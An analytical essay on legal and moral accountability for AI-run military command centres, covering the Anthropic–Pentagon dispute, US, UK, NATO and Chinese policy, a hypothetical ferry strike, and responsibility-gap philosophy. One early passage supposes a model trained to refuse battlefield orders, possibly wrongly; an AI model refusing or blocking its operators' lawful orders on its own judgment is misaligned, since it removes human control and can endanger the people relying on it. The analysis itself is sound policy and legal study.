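The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

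Judge Lin ruled on retaliation for criticism, and the appeals court ruled on the secretary's powers under a purchasing law. Neither court decided whether AI should control weapons or what limits a navy should accept from a supplier.

The effect of the limit depends on how the company imposes it. If it is only in the contract, the navy knows about it beforehand and lawyers can argue over a breach later. If the company has trained it into the model, the software might refuse an order during a battle. It might do so wrongly, for instance by mistaking defence against a missile for an unlawful attack, or it might block an order that tired staff should not have approved. A power to disable the system remotely would be the hardest for any navy to accept, because the company, or someone who had broken into its network, could shut down the navy's headquarters in wartime.

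The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The second requirement would also help testers, since a supplier couldn't secretly replace the model they had certified.

The memorandum is less clear about openly agreed limits. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't say this as directly, but suppliers would be wise to expect that reading.

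Amodei's two claims deserve different answers. Whether a model is reliable enough for a task is a technical question, and the company that built it may know more than the customer. Manufacturers routinely state what their equipment can't safely do, and this can prevent dangerous assumptions, like the one some staff apparently made about Palantir's software before the Minab strike. Whether a human should always make the final decision is a policy question. An elected government has a better claim than a company to settle it, within the law, because voters can remove the government but not the company's board.

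Still, if suppliers expect to lose contracts for admitting that a model isn't ready, the navy may learn about the model's weaknesses too late.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's approach depends less on the line between weapons and other software. In a June 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement doesn't always mean that a person watches in real time. The ministry gave the example of a ship that is under attack from hypersonic missiles and might have to fire its defences faster than a person could react.

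The British defence ministry's ethical principles apply to AI across defence. They require clear human responsibility and a defined way for people to control a system throughout its life. In November 2024, the ministry then issued an internal directive on dependable AI that makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for carrying out the policy. A British AI-run headquarters would fall within these rules even if it controlled no weapons itself. However, the ministry hasn't set a minimum time for a veto or a maximum number of orders per officer.

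A June 2026 Russian news report about the American doctrine, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, mentioned in one line that the Financial Times had learned Britain might let AI choose targets. Britain could partly do this under its 2022 policy, because setting the area, time and type of target may already count as "context-appropriate" human involvement. Removing those limits would be a much bigger change.

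NATO's members agreed six principles for military AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. They require that humans remain clearly responsible and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles leave each country to work out the details. In a combined fleet, a British officer might therefore receive orders from an American system that met American rules but didn't give her the kind of control her own ministry expects.

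In a December 2021 paper for the UN weapons talks, China's government also said that weapon systems using AI should stay under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese armed forces don't publish detailed rules comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell what a Chinese fleet headquarters may delegate to AI.

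### Applying the rules to an AI-run centre

The answers differ most according to who carries out the AI's orders.

| Rules | AI advises and an officer orders | AI orders a crewed ship to attack | AI selects targets for armed uncrewed vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Permitted | Not clearly addressed | Permitted after senior approval; some defensive uses exempt |
| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Permitted | Foreseen, with human monitoring | Foreseen as a possible future need |
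| US memorandum (June 2026) | Encouraged | Permitted if people can monitor and correct it | Permitted on the same condition |
| UK policy | Permitted | Permitted if human responsibility and control are clear | Forbidden without context-appropriate human involvement |
| NATO principles | Permitted | Not specifically addressed; humans must stay responsible | Permitted if humans stay responsible and can deactivate it |
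| China's stated position | Not addressed | Not addressed | Acceptable only under human control |

"Permitted" here means only that the ministry's own policy doesn't prohibit something. An attack must still comply with the law of armed conflict, including the duties it places on those who plan the attack.

The case in the middle column is the most troubling under American rules. Senior officials must twice approve a drone boat that hunts enemy ships, but software that selects targets for 20 crewed ships may need no such approval, although it could do far more damage. The crews are a safeguard only if they have the time and information to question the targets they are given.

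A service that isn't sure whether its command software needs senior approval can ask the directive's working group on autonomous weapons for advice, but the directive doesn't require it to.

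## Who could be held to account for an error under existing rules?

Even if a ministry has no rules for command software, older rules on discipline, crime, state responsibility and faulty products still apply to the people and organisations that use it. These rules require different kinds of proof, so one mistake could lead to a dismissal, a payment, both or neither.

An American admiral is fighting a war near a busy strait. She orders an AI-run command centre to stop the enemy from laying mines there for three days. On the second morning, a civilian ferry leaves port late, slows to let a fishing boat pass and opens its stern door. The software labels it a minelayer and directs an uncrewed vessel to attack. A watch officer has 90 seconds to stop the attack, but he is reading another alert and doesn't. The vessel's missile kills 40 people.

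A week earlier, the supplier had delivered an update that changed how the software recognises minelayers. A navy programme office approved it after a short test that included no ferries. Nobody in the navy or the company knew that the update made this mistake more likely. The uncrewed vessel belongs to a squadron whose captain had followed orders to place it under the centre's direction. The ferry flies the flag of a neutral country that is a member of the International Criminal Court.

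### Naval discipline

The navy could act first, because it needs the least proof. Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for their command is "absolute", unless a competent authority has relieved them of some of it or another regulation provides otherwise. *The Commanding Officer*, a chapter published in federal regulations (Department of the Navy, 2014), lets the officer delegate details to subordinates, but this "shall in no way relieve" the officer of responsibility for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command.

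Captains are already responsible for work they delegate to trained officers and for equipment such as a badly maintained pump, so they should also be responsible for work they delegate to software.

It is less obvious whose responsibility is absolute. The rule most clearly fits the captain of the squadron, who neither set the aim nor chose the software. The captain could reply that the admiral took over responsibility for the vessel's attacks by placing it under the centre. The U.S. Navy's *Commanders in Chief and Other Commanders* covers the admiral's duties in a separate article. The Code of Federal Regulations' *The Commanding Officer* extends the rules for commanding officers, where pertinent, to people "standing the command duty". Whether those rules would cover the watch officer depends on the authority his orders gave him.

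A superior who loses confidence in an officer's ability to command can remove the officer from their post, even if there has been no trial, no crime and no proof that the officer caused the accident. The officer keeps their rank and liberty but will probably never command again. The admiral in the ferry case could easily lose her post this way, as the Seventh Fleet's commander did after the McCain collision.

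Criminal punishment requires much more. To convict the watch officer of dereliction of duty, a prosecutor at a court martial would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had a duty, that he knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that he wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. His lawyer would ask what a careful officer could have done in 90 seconds with two alerts on the screen. The prosecutor would have a reasonable case if nine out of ten officers had stopped similar attacks in exercises, but if only one in ten had, a conviction would punish him for doing no worse than most officers.

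The Cove's *The Standard We Have Yet Chosen*, an Australian Army article, describes a very similar problem. A commander must answer for AI target recommendations that they neither built nor reviewed, "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". The article says that Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but doesn't define an operational standard. Without one, it is hard to prove that an officer's conduct fell short.

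The staff who approved the update may be in a weaker position. They had days to think, and they could have expected ferries in a strait. If the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons required a new review after a change of this size and the staff skipped it, the case against them would be even stronger.

### Did anyone commit a war crime?

Attacking civilians is a war crime if the attack is intentional. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, normally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The United States isn't a member of the court, but the court can have jurisdiction over a crime aboard a ship registered in a member state.

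Nobody in the ferry case meets this test. The admiral meant to stop minelayers. The watch officer may not have formed any belief about the target, and the programme office thought it was approving a better classifier.

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) suggests that the issue in such cases is whether relying on faulty AI intelligence was a reasonable mistake of fact. The Rome Statute is more generous to the defendant. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates the required mental element, and the article does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who unreasonably but sincerely believed the ferry was a minelayer would still lack the knowledge that the crime requires.

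Some rules set a lower standard. Additional Protocol I treats certain unlawful attacks as war crimes only if they are "wilful", which the ICRC's commentary reads as including recklessness. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and nobody knew of the defect, so this standard wouldn't be met either. US military law also has an offence of negligent homicide, which doesn't require awareness of the risk. The programme office is more likely to face that charge than a war-crimes charge.

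Prosecutors could try to treat someone as an accessory. Scharf and Bazzy point to Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 for knowingly contributing significantly to a group's crimes. They would extend this idea by treating AI as a "digital co-perpetrator" and holding people liable if they knowingly rely on it in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. The Rome Statute's wording is an obstacle because it refers to a "group of persons" with a common purpose, and a contributor must aim to further that group's criminal activity or know of its intention to commit the crime. The ferry case involves no such group, and software has no criminal intention that the admiral could have known about.

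Other scholars would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty state of mind. Some cite the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which convicted members of criminal groups for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that foreseeability is still a test of the defendant's state of mind, that the Rome Statute doesn't include this form of liability, and that the Cambodian war-crimes tribunal refused to apply it. They are right that a court would be reluctant to convict anyone of a war crime on this basis.

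A prosecutor would also have to establish what the software did. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since the attack, investigators may struggle to reconstruct how it worked at the time. The navy would need to have kept the exact version that labelled the ferry, along with its memory and inputs.

### Command responsibility needs a guilty subordinate

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes of subordinates which they failed to prevent or punish. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese commander held liable for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. For a military commander, Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a prosecutor to prove that:

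- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- the commander knew of it, or should have known in the circumstances;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

People who want to hold commanders liable for AI are drawn to Article 28 because it includes the words "should have known". A prosecutor would have to show that an admiral should have expected an attack on civilians, not that she did. Civilian superiors, such as a supplier's managers, are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

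The ferry case fails on the first requirement. Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that superior and subordinate must both be people. When judges assess effective control, they ask whether a commander could discipline, promote or investigate the forces concerned. An admiral can withdraw software from service, as she can a torpedo, but she can't punish it or send it to a prosecutor, although the doctrine's duties include punishing crimes and referring them for prosecution.

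For the admiral to be liable, her subordinate must also have committed a complete crime, including its mental element. Software can direct a missile at a ferry, but it can't have the guilty mind that the crime requires. The watch officer is certainly her subordinate, but he didn't knowingly attack civilians, so he committed no crime for which she could be held responsible.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, take the opposite view. As Spadaro reports their argument, a commander controls an autonomous weapon much as she controls soldiers, because she can direct, limit, replace or withdraw it. They also argue that the subordinate need only have carried out the outward act of the crime, without a guilty mind. A commander may still be responsible when a subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, and they would treat a machine's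 lack of a guilty mind similarly.

Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the required intent. This reply seems stronger under the current text, because an excuse applies only to someone a court could normally blame, and Article 28 refers to crimes committed by "forces", which lawyers read as organised groups of people.

Scharf and Bazzy propose that judges adapt the doctrine by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to design and test the system carefully, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor it and have a means of stopping it. Discipline would apply to the people responsible, since punishing software makes no sense. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat operators, developers and procurement officers as commanders of the parts of the system they control.

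In the ferry case, this would cover the programme office that approved the inadequate test. But calling an engineer who adjusted a classifier a military commander would stretch the meaning of "effective command and control" a long way. It could also make someone responsible for a war crime because of ordinary carelessness at a desk. Legislators could choose to extend responsibility this far, but judges would find it harder because the Rome Statute requires them to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy.

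The disagreement is partly about whether to change the law or how armed forces use autonomous weapons. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that the main parts of the war-crimes framework need rethinking. Spadaro would keep the legal doctrine as it is and have armed forces use the weapons in ways that give a person enough control to be directly responsible for what the weapons do.

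*Command Responsibility* (2021) similarly uses the doctrine as a guide to design. It proposes that commanders should understand a weapon's abilities and limits, restrict when and where it operates, and be able to investigate its unexpected actions. The admiral limited her order to one strait and three days, but she didn't know the limits of the updated classifier. That gap in her knowledge would be a good reason not to let her use it, though it wouldn't make her guilty of a war crime.

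Additional Protocol I may allow a milder sanction. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* quotes Article 86 as referring to a subordinate's "breach" and to superiors' "penal or disciplinary responsibility". A breach doesn't have to be a crime. If the watch officer carelessly failed to take a required precaution, a country bound by the Protocol might discipline his superior for tolerating such carelessness.

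### State responsibility

The neutral country has a better chance of holding the United States to account than of holding any individual officer to account. International law treats the acts of a state's armed forces as the state's own, even when the forces exceed their orders. A claimant must show that the forces broke an international obligation, but doesn't have to identify a guilty person. The Rome Statute says expressly that its rules on individual guilt don't affect the responsibility of states.

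The United States couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the country helped draft guiding principles, adopted at the UN weapons talks in 2019, under which humans cannot delegate responsibility for obeying the law to machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the states in those talks have also affirmed that accountability can't be transferred to machines. These statements aren't a treaty, but they would make it awkward for the United States to argue that nobody in its navy had attacked the ferry.

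It is harder to say whether the attack broke the law, because armed forces sometimes kill civilians through honest mistakes without violating the law of armed conflict. The neutral country would therefore focus on the duty to take precautions. It could argue that the navy should have included ferries in its tests, checked the ferry's identification broadcasts and allowed more than 90 seconds. The United States would reply that minelaying was an urgent threat and that the officers acted reasonably on the information they had.

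This claim doesn't depend on what one tired officer knew. The neutral country could cite both the programme office's poor test and the centre's short deadline to argue that the navy as a whole had taken too little care. Spadaro notes that breaching the duty of precautions isn't an international crime, but can make a state responsible. On these facts, the claim looks fairly strong.

If the claim succeeded, the United States would owe reparation, which normally means repairing what it can, compensating for the rest and acknowledging the wrong. It might also have to promise not to repeat the error, which could mean withdrawing the update.

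Getting a judgment would be difficult. An international court can usually hear such a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The families would depend on their government to bring the claim, and their government might prefer a quiet settlement. After Flight 655, the United States paid Iran without admitting liability.

The families could sue in American courts, but the US government is immune from claims arising from the armed forces' "combatant activities" in wartime. Suing the officers personally would probably fail too. In 1804, the Supreme Court held a navy captain named Little personally liable for seizing a neutral Danish ship, even though he was following the Navy Secretary's orders. Since 1988, however, federal law has generally made the government the defendant when someone sues its employees over negligence at work, and the combat immunity then applies.

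### Can the families sue the supplier?

A company doesn't automatically share the government's immunity. Its main defence in American law comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court decided that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers involved.

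The defence wouldn't usually protect a supplier that sold a stock model or made a choice the specifications didn't cover. In *Boyle*, the court gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only how much cooling it wants, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

A trained classifier is often like the air conditioner, in that the navy might require it to recognise 95% of minelayers and leave the company to decide how. Nobody would have specified that a late ferry with an open stern door should count as a minelayer. But if the navy had chosen the training data, insisted on a lower threshold for attacking and approved the update after the company warned of the risk to ferries, the company would have a good defence, because the families would be challenging the navy's decision.

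Some appeals courts had gone further and barred nearly all negligence claims against contractors working under military command in combat. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, an employee of a Fluor subcontractor carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him properly. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the bomb, sued Fluor under South Carolina law.

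The majority held that the suit could go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of. The federal interest in protecting combat decisions could override state law only if the conduct was, in effect, the military's own. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent argued that such trials would force courts to examine military decisions anyway, because contractors would defend themselves by blaming the armed forces. The ferry case supports his prediction, because the supplier would certainly ask why the navy had armed the vessel and allowed only 90 seconds for a veto.

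An older case, *Koohi v. United States* (1992), is closer to the ferry. A federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of Flight 655 passengers against the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. The court reasoned that, in combat, nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the armed forces direct authorised force. Hencely wasn't the target of an American weapon, so his case didn't settle how much of that reasoning still holds. His case also concerned state law, whereas deaths at sea might come under federal maritime law or another country's law.

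The families would therefore have a claim worth bringing, but they might not win. They would need to prove that a defect in the update or carelessness by the company caused the attack. Congress could also change the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...* (2026) lists options, including protecting contractors in general or only when they follow specific government instructions.

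Prosecuting the company would be harder. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) includes corporate criminal liability among the possible legal routes for autonomous weapons, but the International Criminal Court can try only individuals, and some countries, such as Germany, don't hold companies criminally responsible. Even where a national court could try the company, an unknown defect would be a weak basis for conviction.

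### How one fact could change the result

On the original facts, the likely results are:

| Person or body | Route | What must be shown | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral | Relief of command | A superior has lost confidence in her | Likely |
| Squadron captain | Relief of command | A superior has lost confidence in the captain | Possible, even without personal fault |
| Watch officer | Court martial for dereliction | He wilfully or negligently failed in a duty | Unlikely if most careful officers would also have missed the error |
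| Programme office staff | Discipline or court martial | They tested or approved the update negligently | Possible |
| Any of these people | Prosecution for attacking civilians | Intent and knowledge | Fails |
| Admiral | Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that she should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Fails, because no subordinate committed a crime |
| United States | Claim by the neutral country | Its forces broke an international obligation | Fairly strong, but a settlement is more likely than a judgment |
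| United States | Suit by families in American courts | The government has given up its immunity | Fails |
| Supplier | Suit by families | A defect or carelessness caused the deaths, and the company has no defence | Uncertain |

Now suppose the admiral had known about the defect. Two days before the attack, the software labelled another ferry a minelayer, and an officer stopped an attack on it just in time. The admiral read the report and left the system running. She would almost certainly lose her command, and a court martial could convict her of dereliction. The neutral country's claim would also be much stronger, since the navy had ignored a warning.

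Convicting the admiral of a war crime would still depend on how likely she knew another error to be. The International Criminal Court's appeals judges have read Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty about future events. Suppose the software mislabels one ferry crossing in 200 and ten ferries cross each day. If nobody intervenes and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 14% over three days and about 95% over 60 days. Letting this continue for three days would be reckless, but the risk would fall far short of virtual certainty. After two months, a prosecutor could seriously argue that the admiral had known civilians would die, although a court might reply that she still hadn't intended to attack them.

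According to Spadaro, a first malfunction puts the operator and the superior on notice. The superior may then have to take the system out of use until someone fixes it. If an operator kept using it with the state of mind that a war crime requires, command responsibility could apply, because the superior would then have a guilty human subordinate.

A disabled alarm would mainly affect the watch officer's liability. Suppose the centre sounds an alarm whenever a target is broadcasting a civilian identity, and he had switched it off because it kept interrupting him. He could no longer blame the 90-second limit alone, and he could realistically be convicted of dereliction or negligent homicide. Switching off the alarm still wouldn't prove that he knew the target was a ferry. If a superior had told him to silence it, much of the blame would move to that superior.

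His position would be far worse if he had recognised the ferry and deliberately let the attack proceed. A prosecutor could then argue that he had knowingly taken part in an attack on civilians, although lawyers would dispute whether failing to press a button counts as taking part. If a court accepted that argument, the admiral could be liable under Article 28 for failing to prevent or punish his crime, provided she knew or should have known about it.

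The supplier would lose most of its defence if it had installed the update without the navy's approval, because it could hardly claim that the government had directed a change the government didn't know about. Under *Hencely*, a contractor that departs from its instructions can't rely on the military's authority. The navy would also have a strong claim against the supplier for breach of contract. The programme office would have a much better excuse, unless its staff should have noticed that the software had changed.

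## Would an AI-run command centre leave no one responsible?

In the ferry case, no court could convict anyone of a war crime, because nobody had the guilty mind that the law requires. Legislators could in principle change the law, but some philosophers think it would be unfair to blame anyone for what certain machines do, whatever the law said. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that someone should answer for, although no particular person can fairly be blamed for it.

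People would probably still be responsible for what an AI-run command centre did, because people would have chosen to build it, buy it and give it authority. But the centre could cause deaths for which nobody deserves punishment, and make it easier to punish the wrong person.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary products. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Users learn how a product will behave from its instructions, whether written or generally understood. This knowledge gives them control over the product, which makes them responsible for how they use it.

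This stops working if a machine keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it covers, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there. The programmer chose a suitable method and applied it correctly, and the vehicle relied on data it had gathered on Mars. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to blame the operator or the programmer. He adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its designer can't remove them all beforehand.

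Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system is working properly, and the AI fully understands the situation and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when an AI is in control.

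Together, the two arguments run like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for a death only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Designers can't control or foresee what a highly autonomous system will do after it has learned from experience.
3. Commanders can't control it either, because the system chooses its own targets.
4. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.
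5. People who fight a just war must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths they cause.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a system in war.

Sparrow accepts that designers are to blame if they were negligent. If they were careful and told the buyer about the system's limits, he thinks responsibility passes to the officer who deploys it. Armed forces would like to treat that officer like one who orders artillery fire, knowing that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison is fair for a weapon that is merely inaccurate. It fits badly with a weapon that is supposed to choose its own targets, because the officer's orders influence its choices but don't determine them.

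Sparrow assumes that punishment, of a machine or anyone else, must make the offender suffer in a way that other people could feel sorry for. No existing weapon is close to being able to suffer like that. If engineers built one that could, it would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put someone at risk.

The claim that someone must answer for deaths in war has a moral and a practical basis. Sparrow thinks that respecting enemies as people requires someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. War crimes prosecutions would also end if nobody could identify the culprits. But he accepts that some deaths in war are accidents with no culprit, and he objects to a weapon only if it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

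### From one weapon to a whole force

A weapon that fails strangely once in its service life might fall within Sparrow's exception for accidents. The exception would be harder to apply to a command centre because it makes far more decisions. If an AI issued 240 orders an hour and one in 10,000 wrongly killed someone, there would be such a death about every 42 hours. If nobody were to blame for any of them, deaths without a responsible person would be a normal result of using the system.

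More people would also contribute to each decision. A company trains the model, a programme office sets its limits, testers examine it, allies supply data, and several watches of officers supervise it. In *Losing the Loop*, published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) rate the risks at five levels of autonomy. At the fourth, where a system acts independently within missions that people have defined, they list "diffusion of responsibility across system lifecycle". At the highest, they list "attribution gaps" and "loss of command clarity". The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the paper doesn't report measurements of any real command.

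There would also be more steps between a commander's aim and the resulting harm. Suppose an admiral tells the centre to keep a convoy route open for a week. On Tuesday the AI moves the minehunters from a side channel to the main one. On Thursday a storm forces a civilian ship into the side channel, where it hits a mine. The AI never attacked the ship, and moving the minehunters was sensible on Tuesday. Sparrow's scenario contains an obvious wrong act, but here investigators would first have to decide whether anyone or anything had made a mistake.

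Human approval doesn't fully solve the problem, because the person approving an attack may be relying on the AI's label for the target. Sparrow raises the same difficulty about fighter pilots whose computers mark contacts as friend or foe.

### Isn't the commander responsible for taking the risk?

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make choices but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. In their view, Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adult lieutenants who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone can't escape blame by pointing out that the learner was nearly competent.

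On this view, the admiral controls whether, where and for how long to use the system, and if she knows it is unpredictable, she is responsible for taking that risk. She doesn't need to control each order to be responsible. Simpson and Müller would often extend responsibility up to senior officers and politicians.

This is a good answer to the claim that commanders lack control, and it also helps answer the claim that they lack foresight. Matthias argues that statistics don't settle responsibility, because an average can't guarantee that a machine won't make a particular mistake. But people are often responsible for risks they understand only as averages. A drunk driver can't foresee which pedestrian he will hit. The large number of decisions in a command centre may make the responsibility gap look routine, but it also makes deaths more foreseeable. If the centre kills someone wrongly every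 42 hours, its commander soon knows that it will happen again, even if she can't say when or to whom.

Sparrow could reply that a responsible commander might take a justified risk. Suppose the tests were thorough, the limits were tight and the alternative would have killed more people. If the AI then does something terrible, the commander still took a reasonable risk. Another commander might have taken the same risk without anything going wrong. If we blame people for the risks they take, the two commanders deserve the same treatment, and it would be odd to punish either.

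Simpson and Müller accept that this can happen, and call it a "blameworthiness gap". They use a bridge as an example. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and the inspector probably is too. If it collapses because someone drove a 7-ton truck over it when it was marked for 5 tons, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

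They would allow robots a similar margin for error on two conditions. The robots must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare this to a dam above a village. The dam could collapse and drown the villagers, but they are still better off with it if the river would have been more likely to drown them otherwise.

A navy couldn't easily claim this excuse for a command centre today. It would need evidence that the AI endangers civilians less than a human staff does, and existing tests can't establish that for a whole centre. The first few deaths wouldn't establish whether the AI was safe enough either. If the navy accepted one wrongful attack in 1,000, a system that exactly met this standard would still make two or more in its first 1,000 attacks about 26% of the time.

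The excuse may not cover the most capable systems either. Simpson and Müller tentatively suggest that it applies to machines whose goals people have fixed. An agent that can reorder a fleet's priorities would be more like the learner driver, and the people who gave it that freedom would remain responsible for how the agent used it. Until a navy has good evidence that its system is safer than a human staff, the leaders who put it in charge would be taking a risk they can't justify. The blame would then fall on them, so there would be no responsibility gap.

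### Many hands or no culprit

Several people can be responsible for the same death, and adding another doesn't excuse the others. But when many people contribute, it is hard to say who is responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It differs from a true responsibility gap, in which investigators could know exactly what everyone did and still find nobody at fault.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a good example of the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Regulators had paid too little attention to how plants maintained their valves. Two days before the accident, a worker left a valve closed after a routine test, and nothing in the control room showed its position. During the accident, another valve jammed open and cooling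 water drained away. The designers had provided no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted.

Matthias's example of a true responsibility gap is a simpler Mars vehicle that doesn't learn. A technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm, with each radio signal taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody did anything wrong, and the public bears the cost.

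Most errors in an AI-run command centre would probably resemble Three Mile Island more than the Mars vehicle. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* argues that autonomous weapons' errors are likely to come from a series of linked mistakes by people and machines. It recommends holding the whole system of people and technology accountable, since human and machine error are increasingly difficult to separate.

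Shared responsibility is a problem because each person's share may be very small. If seven people each make a minor mistake of the kind most staff make every month, and together these mistakes kill 40 people, each of the seven deserves a reprimand at most. All seven are still responsible, but seven reprimands would seem an inadequate response to 40 deaths, and the victims' families would have reason to feel that nobody had really answered for the deaths.

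One response is to hold the whole organisation responsible. In 1998, an American military jet on a training flight in Italy cut the cable of a cable car, killing 20 people. Senator Charles Robb urged the United States to compensate the families. He conceded that people might never know which individual act caused the accident, but thought it was clear that "ultimate responsibility lies with the United States".

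### Strict accountability and the moral crumple zone

Naval officers may find the debate puzzling, because navies already hold captains accountable for things they didn't control. A captain can lose her command because a sailor ran the ship aground while she slept. On this view, a navy could close the responsibility gap by declaring that whoever commands an AI-run centre is accountable for everything it does.

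There is a good case for such a rule. Officers know the terms when they accept command, and the usual penalty is losing their post, which is much milder than prison. The rule also gives captains a reason to look for problems early. But the rule is fair largely because captains have real power over their ships. They can train the crew, replace a weak officer or slow down in fog.

An officer at an AI-run centre could be held accountable for what the system did without having the power to control it. She might have no say in which model the navy bought, no access to its test results and no power to delay an update. If she also had only seconds to stop an order, punishing her for failing to do so wouldn't make the next officer more likely to succeed.

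Such an officer would be what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The officer would absorb blame and protect the technology and the people who designed and managed it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a newspaper ran a headline blaming it mainly on "human error". The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

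Elish doesn't claim that the operators were blameless, and they did turn off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. People with limited control still bear some responsibility, so a watch officer who ignored a clear warning shouldn't escape punishment on the grounds that he was a crumple zone.

Strict accountability therefore makes more sense for senior people than for the watch officer. An admiral who could have refused the system, limited its tasks or demanded more staff had something like a captain's power over a ship. If she had none of these powers, strict accountability should apply to whoever did.

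### What to do when nobody is to blame

Even with these replies, there could still be deaths for which nobody deserves punishment, or for which each person's share of the blame is tiny. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several ways to deal with such cases.

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous system armed with torpedoes that sinks a cruise ship without anyone having intended it or acted recklessly. Some lawyers would respond by making negligence a war crime. Crootof objects that deadly accidents are so common in war that every commander could become a war criminal, and the label would lose its force. She would instead rely on the equivalent of tort law, the branch of civil law that lets injured people claim compensation without proving a crime.

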